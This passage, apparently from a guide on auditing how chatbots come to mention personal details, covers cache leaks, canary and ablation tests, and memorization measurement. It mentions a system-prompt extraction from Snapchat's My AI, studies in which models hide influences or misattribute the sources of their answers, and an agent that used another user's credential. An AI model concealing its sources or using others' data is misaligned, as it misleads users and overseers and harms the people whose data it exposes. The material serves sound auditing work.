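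Wrongly keyed caches could cause the second kind of leak. A cache temporarily stores results that are slow to fetch, each under a key, and returns the stored result when the same key comes up again. Suppose an email assistant uses only the words of the request as the key. One customer asks for "my latest messages", and the software stores the result under those words. When a second customer makes the same request, the software returns the stored result, and the model reads the first customer's messages. Including the account in the key prevents this. The fault affects everyone who uses the same words until the stored entry expires, so it should be easy to reproduce before then. The service's logs would show that the second customer's result came from the cache instead of their mailbox.

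Chatbots that analyse files can have a similar problem. The service copies each upload to a temporary folder, where the model can list and open files. If the software reuses the folder for another customer without emptying it, the model can open the previous customer's staff list and put a name from it in the answer. Records of the model's tool use would then show a file that the user never uploaded, possibly dated before the session began.

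The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 involved shared connections. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces it to a software library for Redis, a program that keeps frequently used data ready so that the service doesn't have to query its main database each time. The fault worked as follows:

1. ChatGPT's servers kept a pool of open connections to Redis. Each request borrowed a connection and returned it afterwards.
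2. Requests went into one queue and responses came out of another, in order.
3. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection.
4. The next request to use that connection could pick up the leftover response, even if it belonged to another user.
5. In most cases the leftover data was of the wrong type and caused an error. When the type happened to match, the server treated the data as valid.

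At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI introduced a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of another active user's chats, and may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The fault may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

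The 1.2% is a share of paying subscribers active in those nine hours, not of all ChatGPT users, and it includes everyone whose details may have been exposed. A stranger could have seen the details only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting a subscription page during the window. OpenAI believed that strangers actually saw the data of extremely few people.

The incident shows that cross-user leaks happen at large providers. It is weaker evidence that such leaks affect what models write, because the data appeared in the chat list, on account pages and in emails, and OpenAI did not report that any of it entered a model's context. But a service that fetched users' memories over connections with the same fault could give the model another user's memories.

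This kind of fault leaves several traces. Step 5 implies a burst of errors along with the leaks. The exposed records belong to people who were active at about the same time, and other users are likely to report similar problems. OpenAI combined several data sources to identify the affected users. It also improved its logging and added checks that cached data matched the user who requested it. A user who suspects such a fault can report the exact time of the answer, so that the provider can look for the other person's request.

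### Prompt caching and the timing signal

Prompt caching also involves a store that users may share, but in normal operation it never gives one user another's text. A model has to process the whole prompt before it writes its first token. The service can keep the intermediate results and reuse them for another prompt that begins with the same text, so the answer starts sooner. Reusing them does not change what the model does, because in current chat models the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it.

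Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether one customer could detect another's prompts from this difference in speed. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which no one else was likely to have sent. One account sent a prompt, sometimes several times. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%, and the researchers measured the time to the first token. They also timed entirely new prompts for comparison.

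They collected 250 times of each kind and looked for the largest gap, D, between the shares of the two groups that had finished by any given moment. If caching made no difference, the probability of a gap at least that large would be approximately

p ≈ exp(−2D² · nm/(n + m))

where n and m are the numbers of measurements, here 250 each. The researchers required p to be below 10⁻⁸, which takes a gap of about 27 percentage points. Such a strict threshold makes a false alarm very unlikely, but the test could miss a cache that saves little time.

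In September and October 2024, the audit found prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers, and at 7 of those 8, customers in different organizations shared a cache. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only because of a model that turns text into lists of numbers. For its chat model GPT-4o mini, and for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the audit found sharing only within an organization. The researchers reported the results to the providers before publication, and at least five made changes, so the counts no longer describe current services.

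A fast response reveals only that someone has probably sent a prompt with the same beginning recently. An attacker has to supply that beginning first, and in this audit it was 4,750 tokens long, so the result does not show that anyone could detect a two-word name this way. A shared prompt cache is a privacy problem, for instance for a company that wants to hide which document it is analysing, but on its own it can't make Marcus Chen appear in a stranger's story. That would take an additional fault, such as software attaching one prompt's stored results to a different prompt, so that the model in effect read a stranger's text.

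Prompt caching shows up in response times. More than half of the services also returned timing information with their answers, often in undocumented fields. Someone who saved only the text of an answer can't tell whether the cache was used, but they don't need to know that to explain why a name appeared in the answer.

### Facts inferred from the user's own words

A model can infer personal details from the user's own words, without any stored data. In 2023, Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a comment from someone who was always stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered that the writer was from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. A user who does not know that the term is regional may think a chatbot that mentions Melbourne has access to stored data about them.

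The researchers also tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles, asking for facts such as age, location and income. The best results were about 85% correct on the first guess and 95% within three. These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, which they made by reading the profiles and, for the hardest ones, searching the web. About a quarter of the labels were for the writer's sex, which a blind guess often gets right.

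Later work studies chatbot conversations instead of forum posts. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research that extends the concern to personality traits, and other research in which leakage of personal attributes accumulates over repeated interactions.

A model infers things about a user from clues in its context. If the clues are in the current conversation, a reader can often point to them, and the same words from a different account should lead to the same guess. With memory on, the clues may be spread over months of chats. A user might mention a hook turn in March and a delayed tram in June, then get a story set in Melbourne in July. Searching the old chats for "Melbourne" would find nothing, even though the model inferred the city from them.

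## How can an auditor test whether stored data supplied the detail?

An auditor who thinks a stored email supplied the name in a story can remove the email, ask for the story again, and see whether the name still appears. Researchers call this ablation. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the auditor has to compare how often the name appears across repeated runs with and without the email.

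### The steps in order

1. Save the whole conversation, with the time, the model version and the settings for memory, search, custom instructions and connected apps. If the product shows the model's reasoning or a list of sources, save those too.
2. Write down what will count as a match and how many runs there will be.
3. Inspect whatever could have been in the context: saved memories, the memory summary, connected files and, if access allows, the retrieval logs.
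4. Run the original prompt many times from a clean account with no user data, to measure the base rate.
5. Run it in the user's account with memory on and with memory off, alternating between the two.
6. Run it from several other accounts and compare the rates.

The auditor saves the evidence first because later steps can change it. Deleting a memory changes what the next run receives, and a chat in which the user asks about the name can become a source for later chats. In *GPT referenced information from a completely separate conversation history*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes ChatGPT repeating a street address from another chat. The post identifies the conversation but doesn't include memory settings or reruns, so readers can only guess at the cause. One reply suggests the memory feature.

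For step 3, reading the entries is more reliable than relying on what users remember telling the chatbot. Across 7,051 updates, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) confirmed Dash and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT saves most memories unprompted.

Steps 4 and 5 both produce runs without memory, so an auditor can compare them. If the name appears more often in the user's account with memory off than in a clean account, the model may still be receiving other account data, such as the account name or a custom instruction.

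### Memory on and memory off

Suppose the auditor reruns the request that produced Tobias Lindqvist, and the name appears in 12 of 40 runs with memory on and in 1 of 40 with memory off. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if memory had no effect. In that case the 13 stories with the name would fall at random among the 80 runs, and the chance that at least 12 of them fall in the memory-on half is

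[C(40,12)·C(40,1) + C(40,13)·C(40,0)] / C(80,13) ≈ 0.0007

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is a one-sided test, which counts only results where memory raises the rate. That is reasonable if the auditor wrote down the expected direction beforehand.

The 0.0007 is good evidence that memory affects how often the name appears, but it is not the probability that the original match was a coincidence. The share of appearances that memory accounts for is a better guide. At the memory-off rate, we would expect 1 of the 12 appearances, so the other 11, or 92%, are probably due to memory, assuming that memory never stops the model from using the name. If memory was on in the original conversation, 92% is also the estimated probability that memory supplied the name in the original story.

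That figure is imprecise because it depends on a single match in the control runs. The rate with memory is 12 times the rate without it, but an approximate 95% interval for this ratio is 1.6 to 88, so memory's share could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. More control runs would narrow this range. If the name appeared in 10 of 400 runs without memory, for example, the range would be 82% to 96%.

If the name Marcus Chen, by contrast, appears in all 40 runs with memory and in 39 of 40 without, the p-value is 0.5, and memory accounts for almost none of the appearances. This result doesn't rule out that the emails were in the context, because a name that already appears in nearly every run can hardly become more frequent. To check, the auditor can replace the colleague's name in the stored emails with a rare one and run the request again. If the rare name starts to appear in the stories, the emails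 are reaching the model, though they still would not explain why Marcus Chen appeared in the original story.

Forty runs are enough to detect only large effects. If memory raised a name's rate from 1% to 5%, the auditor would need more than 200 runs in each condition for an 80% chance of a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

Turning memory off also removes everything else the service has stored about the user, which could itself change the story. An auditor can control for this by adding a third condition with a memory of similar length that doesn't mention the colleague. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) used neutral memories in this way to study how stored preferences affect advice. With a neutral memory, two models never picked an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. After the researchers planted a preference, the models did this in 80–95% of answers, so the content of the memory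 mattered and not only its presence.

### Keeping the rest of the test equal

Each run with memory on can contaminate the next, because a story about Tobias Lindqvist becomes part of the chat history. ChatGPT's temporary chats avoid this. According to OpenAI, they don't create or update memories, even when the user lets them draw on existing ones. An auditor can use personalized temporary chats for the runs with memory on and "Unpersonalized" ones for the runs with memory off. Unpersonalized chats also remove custom instructions and plugins, so those need a separate test if they mention the colleague. The auditor should not save any of these chats, because saving one turns it into a regular chat that can feed memory.

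Researchers can also contaminate tests with stored data about themselves. When Willison asked ChatGPT to locate a photo, it already had his neighbourhood in memory. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that covers whether sessions had persistent memory and warns of spillover from other chats. The paper's researchers avoided this spillover by making every request independently through the API, which programmers use to send text directly to a model.

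Testing through the API is cleaner than testing through an app, but the results may not apply to the app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports this problem for benchmark scores. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times more often in the chat product than through the API, though the differences were much smaller for GPT-5.

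Hidden product instructions are one possible reason for such gaps, and they can also contain user data. In 2023 a student, David An, got Snapchat's chatbot My AI to reveal its instructions. Fortune (2023) reported that they included the user's city and local time, along with the words "Do not mention the user's current location". A clean API test of the underlying model would have missed this source.

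The model can also change during the test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that companies may alter a model or the software that runs it, even when the version label stays the same, and counts three incidents in 2025 in which X users received the chatbot Grok with modified hidden instructions. If the auditor ran all the memory-on tests on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, an update in between could look like an effect of memory. Alternating the two conditions spreads the update's effects across both.

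A short check before and after the test can reveal some of these changes. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that a model's distribution of one-token answers can help identify it, because different models favour different answers. An auditor could ask the model for a random number 50 times at the start of the test and again at the end, then compare the results. A large shift would be a reason to discard the runs, but a small update could go undetected. Where a service returns token probabilities, the method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* is far more sensitive and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

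### Canaries in live accounts

Comparing rates works poorly for cross-user leaks, which may affect only one request in many thousands. The auditor can instead plant a canary, a randomly generated marker, in one account and look for it in the outputs of another. A single appearance can be strong evidence of a leak.

The marker has to be long enough that chance matches are negligible. Suppose the auditor plants m markers of b random bits each and checks c places in the outputs where a marker could begin. The expected number of chance matches is then at most

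m·c / 2ᵇ

With 1,000 markers and a million outputs, each with 1,000 possible starting points, m·c is 10¹². To keep the expected number of chance matches below one in a million, the markers need 60 bits, or 15 hexadecimal digits. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses canaries to test methods for keeping examples in a prompt private. One type of canary has 64 hexadecimal digits, far more than this calculation requires. However, the software may shorten a long marker, or the model may miscopy it. If the auditor then accepted a match on eight digits in a fixed position, the expected number of chance matches could be as high as about 230.

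A memory feature that saves only what seems useful may not save a string of random digits. It may be more likely to save the marker as part of a plausible fact, such as the reference code for a monthly order. The marker could also be six ordinary words drawn at random from a list of 2,048, which gives 66 bits of randomness, though a summary might keep only some of the words. The draw requires a proper random-number tool, because a chatbot's choices could be as repetitive as Irregular's passwords.

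A random string makes a better canary than a name. If an auditor planted the name Elena Vasquez in one account and then found it in another, the match would prove nothing, because Claude often invents that name. A more unusual name is safer, but the auditor doesn't know how often Claude would produce it by chance. With a random string, the auditor knows an upper limit on chance matches before running any tests.

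The auditor should also look for the marker in later chats from the account where they planted it. If it never reappears there with memory on, its absence from other accounts means little, because the service may not have stored it or the prompts may not have brought it out. Planting a different marker in each place, such as a chat, a file and an email, helps to identify the route if one of them appears in another account.

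Typing the marker into the second account would spoil the test, since the model could then copy it from the prompt. The auditor should search the saved outputs instead. *ContextLeak* does put the canary in some prompts, but it asks the model whether the same string is also in the hidden text. The evidence then comes from comparing the answers with and without the canary there. The auditor should also turn off the use of chats for training and keep the marker off the web. Otherwise it could reach the second account through a search or a later model's weights. (Canaries planted in training data deliberately serve a different test.)

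### Finding the responsible part of the context

When the auditor has the full context, ablation can narrow the source down to a particular sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a widely used way to do this without removing every sentence separately:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, and compute the probability p that the model would still write the original words.
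3. Repeat this with other random selections.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts p from which parts remained.

The formula has the form

log[p/(1 − p)] ≈ a + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if part i remained and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ estimates how much part i contributes. If removing the email would lower the probability of "Tobias Lindqvist" from 40% to 1%, its weight would be about 4.2. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because only a few sentences usually matter. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

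The auditor should score only the name, at its first appearance in the story. By the second appearance, the name is already in the text the model has written, so the email may hardly matter. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against treating the influence of earlier output as an answer to a question about the prompt. Even at the first appearance, the email could already have influenced the preceding text, for instance by giving the story a Swedish setting. Rerunning the whole story without the email would capture that effect too.

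Duplicates can also hide the source of a detail. If the name Tobias is in both an email and a saved memory, removing only one may not change the output, so both may seem irrelevant. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested for this problem by adding overlapping passages to prompts. Random removal helps somewhat, but while about a quarter of the selections leave out both of two copies, only about one in 32 leaves out all of five. Searching for every copy of the name and removing them together is simpler.

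Newer methods mostly try to reduce the computation required. *ContextCite* needs new ablations for every answer, whereas *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) learns to estimate their effects from the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much it draws on each earlier token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token separately. Doing this directly takes one model evaluation per token, or 10,000 for a 10,000-token context. The paper's method reaches an error of about ε with a number of evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the context is. The guarantee requires the model's output to change smoothly as tokens fade out, and the method needs access to the model's internals. The paper tests it on a one-billion-parameter model.

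None of these tests solves the Marcus Chen problem, because removing a passage doesn't remove what the model has already learned. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts, then gave them questions with three passages from the training texts and three from texts they had held back. They adapted four attribution methods to label the source of each passage, but none scored above 52%, where guessing would score 50%. The correct labels were based on whether a passage came from the training texts, not whether the model relied on it, so the scores may understate how well the methods detect use.

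Examining a model's internal states gives an auditor only partial evidence. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal states with and without a document in the context. The difference often indicated whether the document was likely to have been in the training data, but they stress that it can't certify which source a particular answer used.

### When the test finds nothing

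If a marker appears in none of 300 runs, its true rate is probably below about 1%. At a rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 0.99³⁰⁰, or roughly 5%, chance of seeing no matches. (The Wilson interval, which is two-sided, gives a slightly higher limit of 1.3%.)

That may be reassuring about a memory feature, but it is very weak evidence against a rare fault. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the chance that 300 tests all miss it is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%. The auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once. If the model used the leaked name in only 40% of the affected stories, the auditor would need about 75,000 runs for the same chance of seeing the name.

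Even these numbers hold only if the fault occurs at random and at a constant rate. A million tests run one week before the ChatGPT fault of March 2023 would have been little help in estimating the risk on the day, because a server change triggered the leaks. A null result therefore applies only to the accounts, settings and hours that the auditor tested. The exact time of the original answer may be more useful than thousands of later runs.

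A null result for names also does not rule out the less visible effects of memory that Huang and colleagues found. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stored facts in a model's routine answers. A judge given only the text detected 8% of the facts that were present. A classifier trained on that model's answers detected 64%, but with many more false alarms. At the judge's false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 14%.

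### Asking the model where the detail came from

Users often start by asking the chatbot, but it may deny having data it has or claim to have data it lacks. In *How did ChatGPT determine my location?*, a forum user reports that ChatGPT mentioned their location, then called this a mistake and denied having any personal data the user had not supplied. The user found no hint of the location in their own chats. The denial doesn't rule out a source such as the internet connection, and My AI shows that a product's instructions can discourage a model from mentioning data it has.

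*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their outputs are unlikely to reflect real introspection, because models lack access to the processes that generate those outputs. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found evidence that this claim is too broad, at least for a very simple question. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge.

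After the model had answered, but before asking it about the source, the researchers removed or replaced the document in the model's stored intermediate results. The reported source never changed. They then copied in the intermediate results for the question and answer from a run with a different document, leaving the words the same. In every case, the reported source changed to match that run. The model's report of its source therefore depended on information stored when it produced the answer, and was not just a guess from the visible text.

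This doesn't show that such reports are usually accurate. The researchers kept only runs where the answer and the reported source were what they expected, and the model had just two sources to choose from. A real product may also drop a retrieved email from the context after the answer. If it then processes the conversation again without the email, the later explanation can't draw on the same trace.

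Models do much worse when they have more to keep track of. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six open models word pairs. For some pairs the user supplied the second word, and for others the model made it up. When asked later, the models correctly identified 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 76% and 38%, so the models tended to attribute their own words to the user. Their confidence did not indicate whether they were right. A chatbot that says "you mentioned Tobias earlier" could be making the same mistake.

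Explanations also leave out real influences. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a hint in the prompt in only 21% of 1,908 trials, but when asked directly they confirmed seeing it 99% of the time. Asking directly is therefore better than waiting for the model to volunteer a source, provided the auditor also asks about something that was not in the context. If the model says yes to both questions, its answers are not evidence of what the context contained.

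If a product shows the model's reasoning, the reasoning can reveal influences that the answer omits. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open reasoning model. In 55% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not. In another 12%, neither mentioned it, so an auditor can't rule out stored data just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

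Training may eventually make self-reports more reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that a model's faithful reports of its trained preferences emerged much later in training than the preferences themselves. For now, a model's explanation is most useful as a lead. If it names a chat or email, the auditor can check that source for the detail, then rerun the test without it. Another quick check is to ask about a different character in the same story. If the model claims that the user mentioned someone who appears nowhere in the context, its account of Tobias deserves little weight.

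### What users, outside auditors and providers can establish

| | Evidence available | What it can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own chats, memory entries, source list, tests with memory on and off | Whether memory makes the detail more common in this account | The full context of the original answer |
| Outside auditor | Many accounts, canaries, recorded API requests | The base rate, and a cross-user leak if a canary crosses over | Usually the fault behind a leak and the number of people affected |
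| Provider | Full context, retrieval logs and account records, if it kept them | Whether the detail was in the context, and whose data it was | Whether the model would have written it anyway, until someone tests that |

A user who works through the API can sometimes do better than the table suggests by recording the exact text they send, though few do. In *Gemini API Privacy Concern*, a user reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote their English name in a clean session. They had set no hidden instructions and had checked the conversation for the name. But they were using Lobe-Chat, a separate program that assembles the request, so a record of what Lobe-Chat sent would have been better evidence than the visible conversation.

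*Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) shows how a provider can separate three questions that look alike from outside: whether another user's credential reached an AI agent's prompt, whether the agent used it, and whether the other user's account changed. The agent's memory held several users' login credentials. In 29 runs, it used someone else's credential and still passed the official check for completing its task, so an auditor who saw only the finished task would have missed the problem.

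Logs help an auditor only if the company recorded the relevant data. VentureBeat warned that ChatGPT's incomplete source list could conflict with a business's own audit logs. For the original story, the provider would need the exact text the model received, including any memory summary as it stood at that moment, because a summary updated since then may no longer contain the name.

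## How do memorization tests separate recall from common text?

If the colleague's name and phone number were on a public page that the model trained on, they may be in its weights, and turning off memory won't remove them. An auditor can't take the page out of a trained model and rerun the request, as they could with an email in the context. To test whether a detail came from training data, the auditor has to measure how probable the model makes it and determine whether a model that had never seen the page would make it just as probable.

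Researchers call getting memorized text out of a model with prompts extraction. Some memorized text does not come out under any known prompt, so a failed attempt doesn't show that the text is absent from the weights. A successful attempt is much better evidence that the text is memorized, provided the text is distinctive. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who argues that when a large and unique enough passage comes out, "the only possible explanation is that the model has somewhere internally stored" it. Most of the disagreement is about what counts as large and unique enough.

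### Completing a passage from its true opening

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could reproduce personal identifiers, software licences and code from its training data. In the test that later became standard, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether the next 50 tokens it generates match the original. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most probable token, so each passage either passes or fails.

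With sampling, a passage may come out on some attempts and not on others. The probability of an ending s after an opening p, written P(s | p), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as with the two parts of a name. The chance of seeing the ending at least once in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − P(s | p))ⁿ

If P(s | p) is 0.001, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing s at least once, and about 3,000 have a 95% chance. Anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate this without running the attempts.

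### Planting text and removing it

A developer can run a cleaner test by planting canaries in the training data. Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure for this, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The developer draws a random code from a set R of possible codes, adds it to the training data, and trains the model. The developer then ranks every code in R by the probability the model gives it. The exposure of the planted code s is

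exposure(s) = log₂|R| − log₂ rank(s)

With a million possible codes, a planted code that ranks first has an exposure of about 19.9, and one that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 10. If training left no trace of the code, every rank is equally likely, and the chance of an exposure of at least e is about 2⁻ᵉ, or about 1 in 1,000 for an exposure of 10.

Exposure measures how well a model retains text that resembles the canary and occurs equally often in the data. It can't show whether a real person's phone number is in the weights. For real text, the most direct test is to train models with and without it. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2023) called the difference counterfactual memorization:

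mem(x) = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

The score measures how well a model predicts the text x, for instance log P(s | p). If models complete a sentence equally well whether or not it was in their training data, they have not memorized it in this sense.

This is the same kind of ablation an auditor performs on stored emails, but it requires new training runs for every text tested. No outside auditor could retrain a commercial chatbot this way, and even a developer could afford the runs only for small models.

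### Why a high probability is not enough

Suppose the colleague's company has a web page that reads "For questions about the payroll software, contact Marcus Chen". An auditor gives a model everything before the name, and the model adds "Marcus Chen". The model may have memorized the page, or it may give this name to anyone who works with software.

A researcher who tests a model only on passages from its training data can mistake copying for memorization. In an extreme example from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a tuned version of the open model OLMo 2 passages in the prompt and told it to repeat them. The model reproduced 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 other passages at the same rate, because it could copy all of them from the prompt.

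They recommend running every test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. For OLMo 2 32B, they took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked the next 10 or 50:

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | Unseen passages reproduced | Probability needed to claim memorization | The same, averaged per token |
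|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0009% | 79% |

(The rates for unseen passages include a small allowance for the limited size of the sample.)

With 10-token endings, unseen passages match about a quarter as often as training passages, so ordinary prediction would produce roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. A 10-token match therefore multiplies the odds that one of these passages was in the training data by only about 4. A 50-token match multiplies them by at least 18, and probably by more, because the one unseen passage that matched turned out to have been in the training data. The comparison is imperfect because new entries may cover newer subjects that are harder to predict anyway.

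The last two columns come from a version of the test that uses probabilities instead of a simple pass or fail. It ranks a passage's probability among those of N unseen passages and calculates

p̂ = (1 + number of unseen passages with at least the same probability) / (N + 1)

If the passage were also unseen, it would be equally likely to land at any rank. Claiming memorization only when p̂ is at most 0.1% therefore limits false alarms to one in 1,000 unseen passages. To meet that threshold, the model must give a 10-token ending a probability close to 1, while 1 in 112,000 is enough for a 50-token ending. The test detects memorization in about 2.6% of the training passages with 50-token endings, after subtracting the expected false alarms, and in 1.1% of those with 10-token endings, even though the raw success rate was ten times higher for the short endings.

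### The prior-aware test

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that doesn't need unseen passages. By Bayes' rule,

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

An ending can therefore be probable because it is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because it belongs with this particular opening. The test counts a passage as memorized only if it meets two conditions:

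P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The ending must come out reasonably often after its true opening, and it must be much more probable there than after other openings. The researchers estimated P(s), the ending's general probability, by averaging its probability after 5,000 random openings from the model's training data.

Their example of a common ending is "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by". Suppose a model has trained on court records, where John Doe often stands in for an unknown person, and that another record contains someone's phone number. The figures here are made up:

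| | "John Doe" | Rare phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after its true opening | 5% | 5% |
| Average probability after random openings | 1% | 1 in a billion |
| Ratio | 5 | 50 million |

A test based only on the first row would treat the two endings alike, since each would appear about once in 20 attempts. If n is 100, John Doe fails the prior-aware test and the phone number passes. Retraining the model without the two passages would probably leave the probability of John Doe near 5% but reduce that of the phone number to almost zero.

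Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to two open model families, Llama and OPT. Of the sequences that earlier methods would have classified as memorized, 55% to 90% failed the test in the largest models. The failure rate was highest for four-token names of people, places and organizations. In a separate collection of passages that each occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

To check the test against counterfactual memorization, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text and retrained one without each of 50 passages. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, which is encouraging, but one accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. The researchers recommend using the ratio to rank passages, not as an exact substitute for counterfactual memorization.

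Failing this test also doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored the text. If a company prints its switchboard number at the bottom of thousands of web pages, a model may have memorized the number and give it after many different openings. The ratio would then be low even though the number came from the training data. This makes little difference for John Doe, but it matters to someone trying to trace a private number.

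The opposite error can occur when a model infers text from clues. Suppose the opening gives Marcus Chen's name and his employer's web domain, and the ending is his email address. Almost no random opening leads to that address, so the ratio is very large, but the model may have built the address from the two clues. This probably happened in most of the correct completions that Luo and colleagues recorded. A comparison with unseen addresses works better, as long as their openings contain the same kinds of clue.

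The prior-aware test also requires a lot of access. The auditor must already know the passage, see the probability the model assigns to a chosen ending, and sample random openings from the training data. Tiwari and colleagues limited their large tests to base models because post-training changes the kind of text a model assigns high probability to, which could bias the estimate of P(s). Commercial chatbots meet almost none of these requirements.

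### Completing text that was removed from training

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must have been trained on a passage to complete it word for word. They found passages that a model could complete, removed them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of them word for word.

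This often happened because near-copies had survived the removal. A web page may exist in several versions that differ by a date or a comma, and deleting one version leaves the others. Cooper and colleagues object that a model trained on a near-copy has, for practical purposes, seen the passage. They count a passage as part of the training data if the data contained any text within a few edits of it. Under that definition, many of Liu and colleagues' cases are ordinary memorization, but cases where only short pieces of the passage remained are harder to explain this way.

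The two groups partly disagree about what "trained on" means, but the finding matters under either definition. If a developer deletes the page with the colleague's phone number, the next model may still produce the number because a copy with different spacing remains in the training data. If a model completes a passage, a rights holder can't conclude that the developer used a particular copy of it.

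### Length and rarity as evidence

A long match is strong evidence of recall because a model that is only predicting could diverge from the original at each token. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, each with a newer book by the same author, published after the training data ended. The most probable 50-token stretch in each newer book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Even at 10⁻²⁷, the average probability per token is about 29%.

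They then counted how much of each older book was more probable than anything in its newer counterpart. The share was 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It was close to zero for *Killer Instinct*, so a book can be in the training data without the model memorizing it. They first had to clean the newer books of text that the model knew from elsewhere, such as the repeated quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in the book paired with *The Hunger Games*.

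Most of this memorized text would never reach a user. An ending with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for memorized text that can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts.

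Length is only a rough substitute for unpredictability. Fifty tokens of a standard software licence appear in countless files, whereas a ten-digit phone number is short but nearly impossible to guess without clues. Tiwari and colleagues searched the web for the passages that scored highest on their ratio and found very few results. The top-scoring passage had only one, which was the same text as in the training data.

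A test for long matches can also miss a name that the model memorized. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few sentences of the novel *Sandman Slim*, which was in its training data. The model wrote a different story, but its narrator was called James Stark and nicknamed Sandman Slim, as in the novel. Neither name was in the prompt. So even if an attempt to extract a page about the colleague failed, his name could still have come from that page.

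### What models reproduce in ordinary use

Most of these tests begin with text from the training data, which few users would type in. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead gave chatbots harmless tasks, such as writing a letter or a tutorial. They found that up to 15% of the output consisted of snippets that also appear on the internet, a larger share than in texts people wrote for the same tasks. They didn't have the models' training data, so they compared the answers with a snapshot of the web, and some matches may be text the models were never trained on.

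Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, avoided that problem by using three base models whose training data is public. Their framework, PropMe, compares what a model can reproduce when given the opening of a training document with what it tends to reproduce otherwise. They generated 200,000 texts of up to 256 tokens and searched the training data for every one. The table shows how many contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data, as a range across four combinations of model and dataset:

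| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
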